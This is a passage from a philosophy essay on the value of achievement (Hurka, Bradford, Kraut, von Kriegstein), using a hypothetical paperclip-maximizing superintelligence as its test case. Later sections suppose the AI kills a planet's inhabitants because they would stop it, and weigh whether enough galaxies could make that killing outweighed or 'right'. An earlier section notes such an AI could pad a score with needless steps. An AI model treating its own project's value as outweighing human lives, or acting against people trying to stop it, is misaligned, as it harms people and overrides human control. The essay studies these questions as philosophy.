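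Like Dunkle, he thinks Bradford's account gives too little weight to getting better at things. Skill lets people do more complex things with the same effort, but if only effort counts, those things are no greater as achievements. In his view, a musician who moves on to harder pieces achieves more even if they take no extra effort. The superintelligence's easy proof could likewise be a considerable achievement if the steps were goals it set itself and organised into a plan.

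### Counting the means

Hurka suspects that bringing many goals together matters more than a goal's extent. The two often coincide, but not always. Standing on a particular summit on a particular day is a very local goal, but it may require achieving many other goals as means. A member of parliament can sometimes affect a whole society for decades just by casting a vote.

His scoring model gives each achieved goal one unit of value for itself, plus one for every other goal the agent achieved as a means to it. Seven unrelated goals therefore score 7. Seven goals score 17 if they form three levels, where the top goal has two means and each of those has two of its own. The four goals at the bottom score 1 each, the two in the middle score 3 each, and the top one scores 7.

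Hurka attaches no importance to the exact numbers and calls this the most simple-minded way of assigning them. He stops at seven goals, and the last three rows of this table apply his rule to structures he doesn't discuss.

| Structure | Number of goals | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated goals | 7 | 7 |
| One goal with six direct means | 7 | 13 |
| Three levels, two means to each higher goal | 7 | 17 |
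| A chain in which each goal is the means to the next | 7 | 28 |
| One goal with a million identical means | 1,000,001 | 2,000,001 |
| Twenty levels, two means to each higher goal | 1,048,575 | 19,922,945 |

A hierarchy of *L* levels with two means to each higher goal scores (*L* − 1) × 2^*L* + 1. The two largest structures contain nearly the same number of goals, but the hierarchy scores about ten times as much. That ranking seems right, because coordinating twenty levels of means takes more planning than doing one thing a million times.

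The chain is more awkward because it scores 11 more than the three-level hierarchy with the same number of goals, although a chain has no branches to coordinate. We can also lengthen almost any chain by describing the task in finer detail. Walking to the door could be one goal that scores 1, or twenty steps that score 210. To prevent this, we would need a rule about what counts as a separate goal, such as requiring the agent to have planned for it separately.

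Even with such a rule, an agent could raise its score by adding steps it didn't need. Hurka's standard of competence rules out much of this, because extra steps usually reduce the chance of success. But an agent whose steps almost never fail could add thousands of unnecessary ones and still have nearly the best possible chance of success, which is enough for competence. A paperclip maximizer wouldn't do this, because needless steps use up material it could make into paperclips, but a superintelligence that wanted a high score might.

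### What is repetition worth?

The model also gives an enormous score for doing the same thing a million times, a result Hurka doesn't want. An assembly-line worker may make thousands of movements as means to a day's pay, but her work doesn't seem to have great value in itself, and Hurka thinks this is largely because the movements are all the same. In his paper with Tasioulas, he suggests counting the types of means to a goal instead of every individual one. He adds that we might even deny significant value to an achievement whose means are all of one repetitive type.

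We also need to decide what the repeated means are worth themselves. For knowledge, Hurka suggests sorting truths into kinds and giving further truths of the same kind either no value or a value that falls rapidly towards zero. Suppose we apply this to goals. A goal counts each kind of means below it only once, and each repeat is worth half as much as the one before. (Halving is an arbitrary choice, but any rapid decline works similarly.)

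The goal with a million identical means now gets one unit for itself and one for the single kind of means it has. The means together are worth 1 + ½ + ¼ + ..., which never reaches 2. The whole project scores just under 4, down from 2,000,001, and a billion more repeats would add almost nothing.

Under these rules, the variety of goals affects the score far more than their number does. The twenty-level hierarchy keeps its score of nearly 20 million if all its goals are of different kinds. But if all the goals on each level are alike, there are only twenty kinds, and the score falls to about 388.

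How we sort goals into kinds therefore matters a great deal. Suppose the maximizer makes a million models of paperclip, each a thousandth of a millimetre longer than the last. These are presumably not a million kinds of achievement. Hurka says that the sorting reflects our judgment that variety is better, and that it isn't a fact of nature. So people can disagree about which differences matter, and someone could make the worth of goals matter again by counting only differences that anybody has a reason to care about.

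A more neutral test is how many different skills a project requires. Varied goals are harder partly because they call for different skills, whereas bending a slightly longer wire doesn't call for a new one. This test works well for people, but a superintelligence might use one general ability for everything, in which case building a starship and bending a wire would count as the same kind of task. We could instead count the skills a human would need, but as with the odds of failure, it is unclear why a human standard should apply.

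Precision can also add value. A professional golfer who aims to land the ball within ten feet of the hole achieves more than one who only aims somewhere near the green. Hurka points out that an amateur's ball also lands on an exact spot, but the amateur didn't choose that spot and couldn't have hit it reliably. A maximizer that deliberately placed every atom of a paperclip would be extraordinarily precise, and that might make the first paperclip a remarkable achievement, but the next one would only repeat it.

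### Building and copying

Suppose the paperclip project has two phases. In the first, the maximizer learns to take stars apart, designs ships that can survive for millions of years, and builds a factory that can make more factories. This may be the most complex engineering anyone has ever done. In the second, the ships and factories repeat the same process in one galaxy after another. This phase produces nearly all the paperclips, but the work is monotonous.

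As an example with invented numbers, suppose the building phase ends with the conversion of one galaxy, and everything up to then forms a twenty-level hierarchy of goals that are all different. That hierarchy scores about 20 million. Suppose also that converting each further galaxy would add the same score if it weren't a repeat. If repeats counted in full, a billion galaxies would be worth about a billion times as much as one. If each galaxy is instead worth half as much as the one before, all the later galaxies together are worth less than the first, and those after the tenth add less than 0.2 percent of the first one's value.

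This gives the copying phase more credit than it deserves, because the maximizer doesn't have to invent the ships and factories again for each galaxy. But galaxies differ. The usual method might fail in some of them, and solving a new problem would add something new to the project. The maximizer doesn't value variety for its own sake, though. It would prefer a single design that worked everywhere, and a better first design would leave it less to achieve afterward.

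Perhaps such a design deserves extra credit for its elegance. Hurka thinks achieving several goals by a single means is valuable, as when the characters in a Henry James novel find words that convey precise information and also avoid hurting anyone. He proposes that a goal might be worth more if it helps realise more goals above it, though he isn't certain how to combine this with the value of complexity.

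A factory design that converts a billion galaxies would then seem extremely elegant, but a billion identical ends should count for little if a billion identical means do. The design would deserve more credit for solving several different problems, such as mining, transport and repair, than for solving the same set a billion times.

The maximizer may also not pursue each conversion separately. If the factories copy themselves without further instructions, its only task in the second phase could be to start the first factory. It would then resemble the member of parliament, whose single vote has effects for decades.

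However, another of Hurka's suggestions seems to make the copying phase more valuable. He asks whether the value of pursuing a goal at a particular time depends only on the means the agent is using then, or on the means it uses at any time. He prefers the second view because it explains the value of unifying a long project, or a whole life, around one goal.

To illustrate this, Hurka spreads the seven-goal hierarchy over four periods. In each period, the agent pursues the top goal, one goal from the middle and one from the bottom. If only current means count, these score 3, 2 and 1, so each period is worth 6 and the total is 24. If means count whenever the agent uses them, Hurka gives each period the full 17, for a total of 68. (Counting only the three goals in progress would give 11 per period and 44 in total, which is still well above 24.)

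By this reasoning, the engineering of the first phase still makes the paperclip goal more valuable at every moment of the second phase. If we add up the periods, the maximizer's score keeps growing as long as it keeps copying, even if it never does anything new. That is hard to reconcile with what Hurka thinks about the assembly line. A worker who once designed a brilliant machine wouldn't keep adding to her achievement by pressing its button for forty years. We could avoid this result by treating further periods like any other repeats, so that each adds less than the last.

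### Are the paperclips great, or only the factories?

If most of the project's greatness comes from the building phase, that greatness could still belong either to the goal of making paperclips or to the means. Under Hurka's scoring, it seems to belong to the goal. In the seven-goal hierarchy, the top goal gets 7 of the 17 units, more than any other. By the same rule, "fill the universe with paperclips" would be the most valuable goal in the project.

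But this depends partly on where we choose to assign the value. When Hurka discusses knowledge, he assigns the extra value of a hierarchy to its higher members, the truths that explain the others. He accepts that we could assign it to the lower members, or to the structure as a whole, and get the same total. If we assigned the extra value of an achievement to the means, the paperclip goal would have just one unit of value.

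We can avoid choosing whether the extra value belongs to higher or lower goals by asking how much value would disappear if we removed the top goal and kept everything else. In the twenty-level hierarchy, 1,048,575 units would disappear, or about 5 percent of the total. This is the top goal's own score if the extra value belongs to higher goals. If it belongs to lower goals, the loss is the top goal's single unit plus the unit that each of the 1,048,574 goals below had for serving it. In the seven-goal hierarchy, the loss is 7 units out of 17, or 41 percent, so the final goal accounts for a smaller share of the value when a project has more levels of means.

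Failure has a similar effect. Hurka suggests that a competent but unsuccessful pursuit might have about half the value of an achievement. Suppose the maximizer reaches all its other goals, but bad luck prevents it from filling the universe with paperclips. On this model, the top goal loses half its score, but the project as a whole loses less than 3 percent.

This result is fairly attractive. The ship that lasts for millions of years and the factory that builds other factories are impressive whatever their purpose, so we could admire them and still think it ridiculous to use them to make paperclips.

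The paperclips give the maximizer something to organise its work around, but any goal that required the same means would do this equally well. Conversely, Hurka and Tasioulas write that the same goal, achieved without complex means, might have just one unit of value. If the maximizer had filled the universe with paperclips by pressing a button, its achievement would have that one unit plus whatever the goal's extent was worth.

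Critics who think skill needs a worthwhile purpose will say this only moves the problem. If paperclips are pointless, a factory that can make nothing else is pointless too, however ingenious it is. The removal test doesn't refute this objection, because it rests on the assumption that achieving any goal in the hierarchy is valuable in itself.

### Do formal measures prove too much?

In his review of Hurka's *The Best Things in Life*, Kraut argues that formal measures count the wrong things as valuable. He doesn't discuss a maximizer, but three of his examples come close to one.

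Hurka thinks the number of blades of grass on your lawn is hardly worth knowing because it concerns such a tiny part of the world. Kraut replies that the number of blades of grass in the universe would be no more worth knowing, even if there were lawns throughout it. The same seems true of achievements. If making paperclips in one galaxy is pointless, spreading the work over a billion galaxies doesn't obviously make it more worthwhile.

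Kraut also gives a political example. If more extended goals are better, he says, then it is better to be mayor of Los Angeles than mayor of Chicago, other things being equal, and the best political life is the one in which you rule the most people. An upper bound on the value that extent adds makes the difference between two large cities very small, but it doesn't reverse the ranking.

Hurka's best response may be to stop counting extent. He says he isn't certain how much weight it has, and he wouldn't lose much, because lifelong plans and political careers would usually still score well for the many goals they bring together. The size of the paperclip project would then matter only if a larger project needed different kinds of means.

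Kraut's other example is harder to deal with. Someone carefully demolishes all the buildings in the world and preserves the materials, for no purpose. This would take an immensely complex plan, so Hurka seems committed to calling it quite an achievement.

Perhaps we object to the demolition only because people need buildings, so suppose that everyone has left the planet and will never return. The project still seems pointless. It also isn't repetitive in the way the copying phase is, because taking apart a cathedral, a dam and a skyscraper requires quite different methods. If Hurka discounts only repetition, the demolition keeps most of its score.

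He would reply that significance as an achievement is only one kind of value. Moore describes two firm commitments in the lectures: that generality is distinct from difficulty in the sense of effort, and that it doesn't depend on the worth of the goal. Good motives and good effects add further value. So the demolition could be a highly significant achievement and still be foolish. Hurka similarly says that trivial knowledge is almost never worth the effort, because there is nearly always something better to do.

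This explains why we shouldn't demolish the buildings or make the paperclips, but Kraut could accept that and still deny that either project is a great achievement. To test this, suppose the demolisher is a machine left on the abandoned planet with no better task available, and its work wastes nothing that anyone could have used. If it takes a cathedral apart without breaking a single pane of glass, and labels every stone so that someone could rebuild it, that seems to be an achievement of some kind, but a much lesser one than building the cathedral, even if the two were equally complex. Hurka can explain at least part of the difference, since he thinks an activity is more valuable when it succeeds in bringing about something good.

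It is less clear that he can explain why the difference seems so large. His model lets us compare one hierarchy with another, but not work out how many units of hierarchy match a given amount of pleasure, knowledge or virtue. If he made the value of complexity small enough that no pointless project is very good, he would also have to say that a great chess career is not very good as an achievement. But our admiration for great chess players was one of his main reasons for valuing difficult activities.

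Kraut instead thinks games are good for athletes and chess players because playing develops and exercises remarkable capacities of body and mind. He doubts that carrying out one's plans for the world is good in itself, and wonders what would be wrong with sometimes leaving things as they are and appreciating their beauty. He sees no value in carrying out a plan that uses no valuable capacity and is merely a complex way of pursuing a trivial goal.

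Hurka could reply that no such plan exists, because connecting many means to an end is itself an exercise of reason. But that is true only if the agent makes the connections. Suppose a clerk assembles a jet engine by following a checklist of ten thousand simple instructions. The work has a complex structure, but whoever wrote the list devised it, and the clerk only had to follow one instruction at a time.

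The factories in the copying phase are like the clerk, since they follow instructions that the maximizer has already worked out. The building phase requires planning, invention and a deep understanding of physics. Kraut writes about human capacities, but if those capacities are also worth exercising in a machine, even he could find something valuable in the building phase.

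## What if the project destroys things of value?

So far the galaxies have been lifeless, and the worst charge against the maximizer was that it wasted its ingenuity. Now suppose some planets are inhabited, and the maximizer takes them apart along with everything else. The killing obviously makes the project worse, but it is less obvious whether it also reduces the project's value as an achievement.

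### Evil achievements

Human crimes raise the same problem. Imagine two poisoners who each kill a hundred people. One empties a bottle into an unguarded well, while the other spends a year getting past guards, alarms and a treatment plant that neutralises most toxins. If difficulty adds value, as Bradford holds, the second poisoning has more essential value than the first. But it is hard to believe that the extra year of work made anything better.

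According to von Kriegstein, Bradford saw no way to exclude great evils from her account of achievement without also excluding lesser ones such as art heists, so she accepts that even the Holocaust may have been an achievement in her purely descriptive sense (Griffin would disagree). Von Kriegstein himself doesn't find it very strange to call 9/11 an achievement that nobody ought to have pursued.

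Calling a crime an achievement doesn't make it valuable, but Bradford's theory of value makes it hard to deny that some crimes have value, because a poisoner may exercise both will and reason to a high degree. She discussed evil achievements in a 2012 magazine article, in *Evil Achievements and the Principle of Recursion* (2013), and in her book.

According to von Kriegstein, Bradford considers making an achievement's value conditional on its product not being evil, but rejects this as "schoolmarmish" because even an impressive practical joke would have no value as an achievement if its result was mildly bad. The alternative is to subtract the harm an evil achievement does, H, from its essential value, E, so that the poisoning is worth E − H. However large H is, though, a difficult enough poisoning would then be good overall, which Bradford finds unacceptable.

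### Loving evil

Her next step is to add a further evil to the scales, using Hurka's principle of recursion. Hurka (2010), in *Right Act, Virtuous Motive*, starts with things that are good or evil in themselves, such as pleasure and pain, and then assigns value to people's attitudes towards them:

- Loving something good for itself is good, as when a benevolent person wants others to be happy.
- Hating something evil for itself is good, as when a compassionate person wants someone's pain to end.
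- Loving something evil for itself is evil, as when a malicious person enjoys someone's pain.
- Hating something good for itself is evil, as when an envious person is pained by someone's pleasure.

Loving something includes wanting it, pursuing it and taking pleasure in it. The principle is recursive because it applies to its own results. Compassion is good, for example, so it is also good to be glad that someone is compassionate.

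A poisoner who wants people dead is pursuing an evil, so his pursuit is evil. Yet the same pursuit is supposed to contribute to the positive value of his achievement, a puzzle that Bradford's paper addresses. Hurka thinks malicious pleasure is good as pleasure but evil as malicious, and usually evil on balance. He would treat achievement similarly. But an intense pleasure can outweigh someone's mild distress, as when people laugh at a mildly malicious joke by the television host David Letterman. By the same reasoning, an elaborate practical joke could be good on balance, which avoids the schoolmarmish result that all such jokes are bad on balance.

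If V is the evil of the pursuit, the poisoning is worth E − H − V. Bradford thinks a very evil achievement would then hardly ever be good overall, but she isn't satisfied with "hardly ever". According to von Kriegstein, she solves this by treating the pursuit as wholly good and assigning V to the combination of the pursuit and its product. Her paper similarly concludes that recursion is best understood as a case of organic unity.

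Von Kriegstein doesn't see how this helps, and the arithmetic supports him, because moving V from the pursuit to the combination doesn't change the total. Bradford admits that an evil achievement could still be good on the whole, and calls this the "one funny bullet to bite". The move changes only the value of the pursuit considered alone. If E is 30 and V is 40, the poisoner's efforts are worth −10 when V belongs to the pursuit, but 30 when it belongs to the combination. This makes the poisoner's efforts look better, which a solution to the problem of evil achievements shouldn't do.

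There may also be a limit on V. According to *simpler view* (2008), a blog post about Hurka's account, Hurka thinks the value of an attitude is always smaller than the value of its object. If we treat the poisoner's pursuit as a single attitude, V is less than H, so any poisoning with an E of at least twice H is good overall. The post objects that, on this principle, the hours someone spends finding the perfect present are worth less than the pleasure it gives. Someone who accepts this objection could hold that malice can be worse than the harm it aims at.

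But even then, evil achievements would always be bad overall only if V grew as fast as E. Perhaps it does, since a man who works for a year to kill people must want them dead very much. The other poisoner might have been just as determined, though, and needed less effort only because he happened to find an unguarded well.

### Hurka's fallback

In a note on genocide in his paper with Tasioulas, Hurka suggests that anyone who can't accept that difficulty adds value to an atrocity could retreat to the claim that only activities with good or neutral aims gain value from being difficult. That claim is enough for his defence of games, because their aims are neutral.

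The fallback makes the value of difficulty conditional, and Hurka has argued that a similar view about pleasure is circular. Hiller (2012), in *The Unusual Logic of Hurka's Recursive Account*, explains the argument with a case involving Ann, Ben and Cat. Ann is enjoying herself, Ben is pained by her pleasure because he envies her, and Cat takes sadistic pleasure in Ben's pain. We want to say that Cat's pleasure isn't good, because it is pleasure in something evil. But Ben's envy is evil only because Ann's pleasure is good. So we have to know which pleasures are good before we can say which attitudes are evil, and on the conditional view the reverse is also true.

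Hiller solves this by starting with pleasures that aren't about anything, or are about something neutral. These are good without further conditions, and the recursive rules determine the value of pleasures about other pleasures and pains. If Ann's pleasure is of this basic kind, it is good, which makes Ben's pain evil, which in turn makes Cat's pleasure evil.

Hiller's approach seems to work for achievement too, although Hiller doesn't discuss it. We can start with aims whose value doesn't depend on any achievement, decide whether difficulty adds value to pursuing them, and then move on to more complicated aims. If this works, the fallback is at least coherent.

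It doesn't exclude the maximizer, though. Making paperclips is a neutral aim, and the maximizer has no malice toward anyone. It kills people because they live on top of metal it can use, or because they would try to stop it. Since its aim is neutral, its project gains value from every difficulty it overcomes, including a planet's defences. If a sadist destroyed the same planet by the same methods to watch the inhabitants suffer, the difficulty would add no value to the project.

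The four recursive rules don't condemn the maximizer either, because they apply to loving evil *for itself*. The maximizer wants people dead only as a means, like a robber who shoots a guard to get at a safe. Many human wrongs are also committed as a means to something else. For example, settlers may drive a people off their land only because they want the land.

### Harmful means and side effects

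The natural amendment is that difficulty adds value only if the agent's chosen means are also free of evil. Hurka already counts the means to a goal as goals themselves, so this would be a small extension of his fallback, and it excludes the robber.

But we then need to know how much of a project loses its value because of one bad means. If the whole project does, a scientist who once stole a bottle of reagent loses all the value of ten years' brilliant work, which is as schoolmarmish as the view Bradford rejected. If only the bad step and its contribution to the goals above it do, the loss can be tiny. In the twenty-level hierarchy that scored nearly 20 million under Hurka's formal measure, removing one goal at the bottom lowers the score by 20 points.

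Under the amendment, a great deal also depends on why people die. If the maximizer kills a planet's inhabitants to stop them interfering, their deaths are a means, but if it dismantles the planet with them on it, their deaths are a side effect, because the plan would have worked just as well if they had all left. It would be strange if killing people by disregarding them spoiled an achievement less than killing them to stop their interference.

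Vaccinating a billion people seems to be a great achievement, even though whoever does it foresees that a few of them will die of rare reactions. So if we count foreseen side effects as well, perhaps they should cancel the value of difficulty only when the harm exceeds the good that the project does. That rule works for vaccines, but standing on the summit of Everest does no good in itself, so a climber who expected to leave an oxygen bottle behind might achieve nothing of value. To avoid that, we would have to let small harms cancel a little of the value and large harms cancel more, which differs very little from subtracting the harm.

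A rule about foreseen effects would also favor agents who don't investigate what their actions will do. The maximizer might never check whether a planet is inhabited, because the answer wouldn't change the number of paperclips. As Hurka points out, caring about goods and evils includes wanting to find out about them, so a prosecutor who convicts an innocent man because she ignored readily available evidence has faulty motives as well as a false belief.

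### Indifference

Perhaps, then, the maximizer's fault is in what it cares about. In Hurka's full account, an ideally virtuous person cares about things in proportion to their value. If one person's pain is five times as bad as another's, the virtuous person should be five times as pained by it. Caring only four times as much is a slight shortfall and not a vice, but large disproportions are vices. Selfish people care much more about their own mild pleasures than about far greater pleasures for others. Cowards care more about avoiding a slight harm to themselves than about something as important as their nation's independence. Hurka also counts indifference to others, such as callousness, as a vice.

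Hurka's examples are about humans, but by this standard the maximizer is about as vicious as an agent without malice can be. It cares only about things that are worth nothing, and not at all about people whose lives are worth a great deal. So Hurka's theory can condemn the maximizer even though its aim is neutral and it doesn't love anything evil.

This vice may not remove the value of the achievement. A novelist who neglects his children to finish a book also cares too much about one thing and too little about another. He is a bad father, and perhaps he shouldn't have written the book, but the book is no less of an achievement.

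The lifeless galaxies raise a similar difficulty. A maximizer that never meets anyone is just as ready to kill as one that does. If its indifference cancelled the value of its work, the work would be worthless even in an empty universe, where it harms nobody. Hurka could reply that virtue and vice belong mainly to the states of mind an agent actually has, not to its dispositions, and that in an empty universe the maximizer has nobody to disregard. This would explain why the vice might be absent from the empty universe, but not why the same engineering would stop being valuable when there were people in the way.

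It therefore seems better to leave the essential value of the achievement alone and count the deaths and the vice separately. Bradford takes this approach to outcomes in *Failure*, where she says a very excellent attempt may be bad overall if it results in nuclear war. We can then call the maximizer's engineering magnificent and its project a catastrophe. But this is plausible only if the value of the engineering can't outweigh the badness of the catastrophe.

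### Weighing the achievement against the dead

In a hypothetical case, the maximizer kills all 10 billion people on the only inhabited planet. We can count each life as one unit of value, ignore the vice for now, and compare two invented measures of the project's worth as an achievement. On the bounded measure, converting *n* galaxies is worth 1 billion × *n*/(*n* + 10), which never reaches 1 billion. On the unbounded measure, each galaxy adds 2,000.

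| Galaxies | Achievement, bounded | Overall, bounded | Achievement, unbounded | Overall, unbounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 500 million | −9.5 billion | 20,000 | about −10 billion |
| 1,000 | about 990 million | about −9 billion | 2 million | about −10 billion |
| 5 million | about 1 billion | about −9 billion | 10 billion | 0 |
| 1 billion | about 1 billion | about −9 billion | 2 trillion | about +2 trillion |

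The achievement never makes up for even a tenth of the loss on the bounded measure, but on the unbounded measure it makes up for all of it after 5 million galaxies. Counting the vice as well only delays that point. If the vice is a lesser evil than the deaths, as Hurka's principle about attitudes implies, the achievement makes up for both before the project reaches 10 million galaxies.

Changing the numbers doesn't help much, because if there is no limit on how valuable an achievement can be, then for any atrocity, some achievement would be great enough to outweigh it.

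This doesn't imply that the maximizer was right to kill anyone. On the consequentialist view Hurka describes, the right act is the one with the greatest surplus of good over evil possible in the circumstances. If the maximizer could have left the inhabited galaxy alone, it would have given up 2,000 units to save 10 billion. Even if it needed that galaxy, it might have had another equally difficult project that killed nobody.

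The hard case arises when the inhabitants would otherwise stop the project and the maximizer has no better option. A consequentialist who accepts the unbounded measure must then say that killing them is right if enough galaxies are at stake. The maximizer's indifference needn't change this. Hurka, following Henry Sidgwick, allows that a prosecutor who acts out of malice may still be doing the right thing.

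Other philosophers can say that killing people is wrong even when it makes the world better. Bradford thinks obligations to others often give us stronger reasons than the value of achievement does, and an obligation not to kill is a plausible example. But someone who accepts both this obligation and the unbounded measure must still believe that a universe with the paperclips and the 10 billion deaths is better than one with neither. They must also believe that a bystander who saved the planet by sabotaging the maximizer before it began would have made things worse.

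Anyone who uses a bounded measure of achievement has to decide where the limit is. With a limit of 1 billion lives, the project can't outweigh the deaths of 10 billion people, but it outweighs the deaths of 500 million once the maximizer has converted more than ten galaxies. The safest limit would be below the value of a single life. Achievement could still matter under that limit, because something worth half a life would be worth years of sacrifice.

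However, limiting the value of each achievement doesn't limit their total value. If the maximizer delegated the work to 30 billion sub-agents, and each had an achievement worth half a life, the total would be worth 15 billion lives, which is more than the planet lost. We could block this by limiting the total value of all achievements. But then, in a universe that already contained enough great achievements, another person's life's work would add almost nothing.

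We could instead deny that any amount of achievement can outweigh a death. This handles the sub-agents, but it has trouble with risk. Every large marathon carries a small chance that a runner will collapse and die. If a death outweighs any number of achievements, and even a small chance of death takes priority over them, then the runners' achievements could never justify holding the race.
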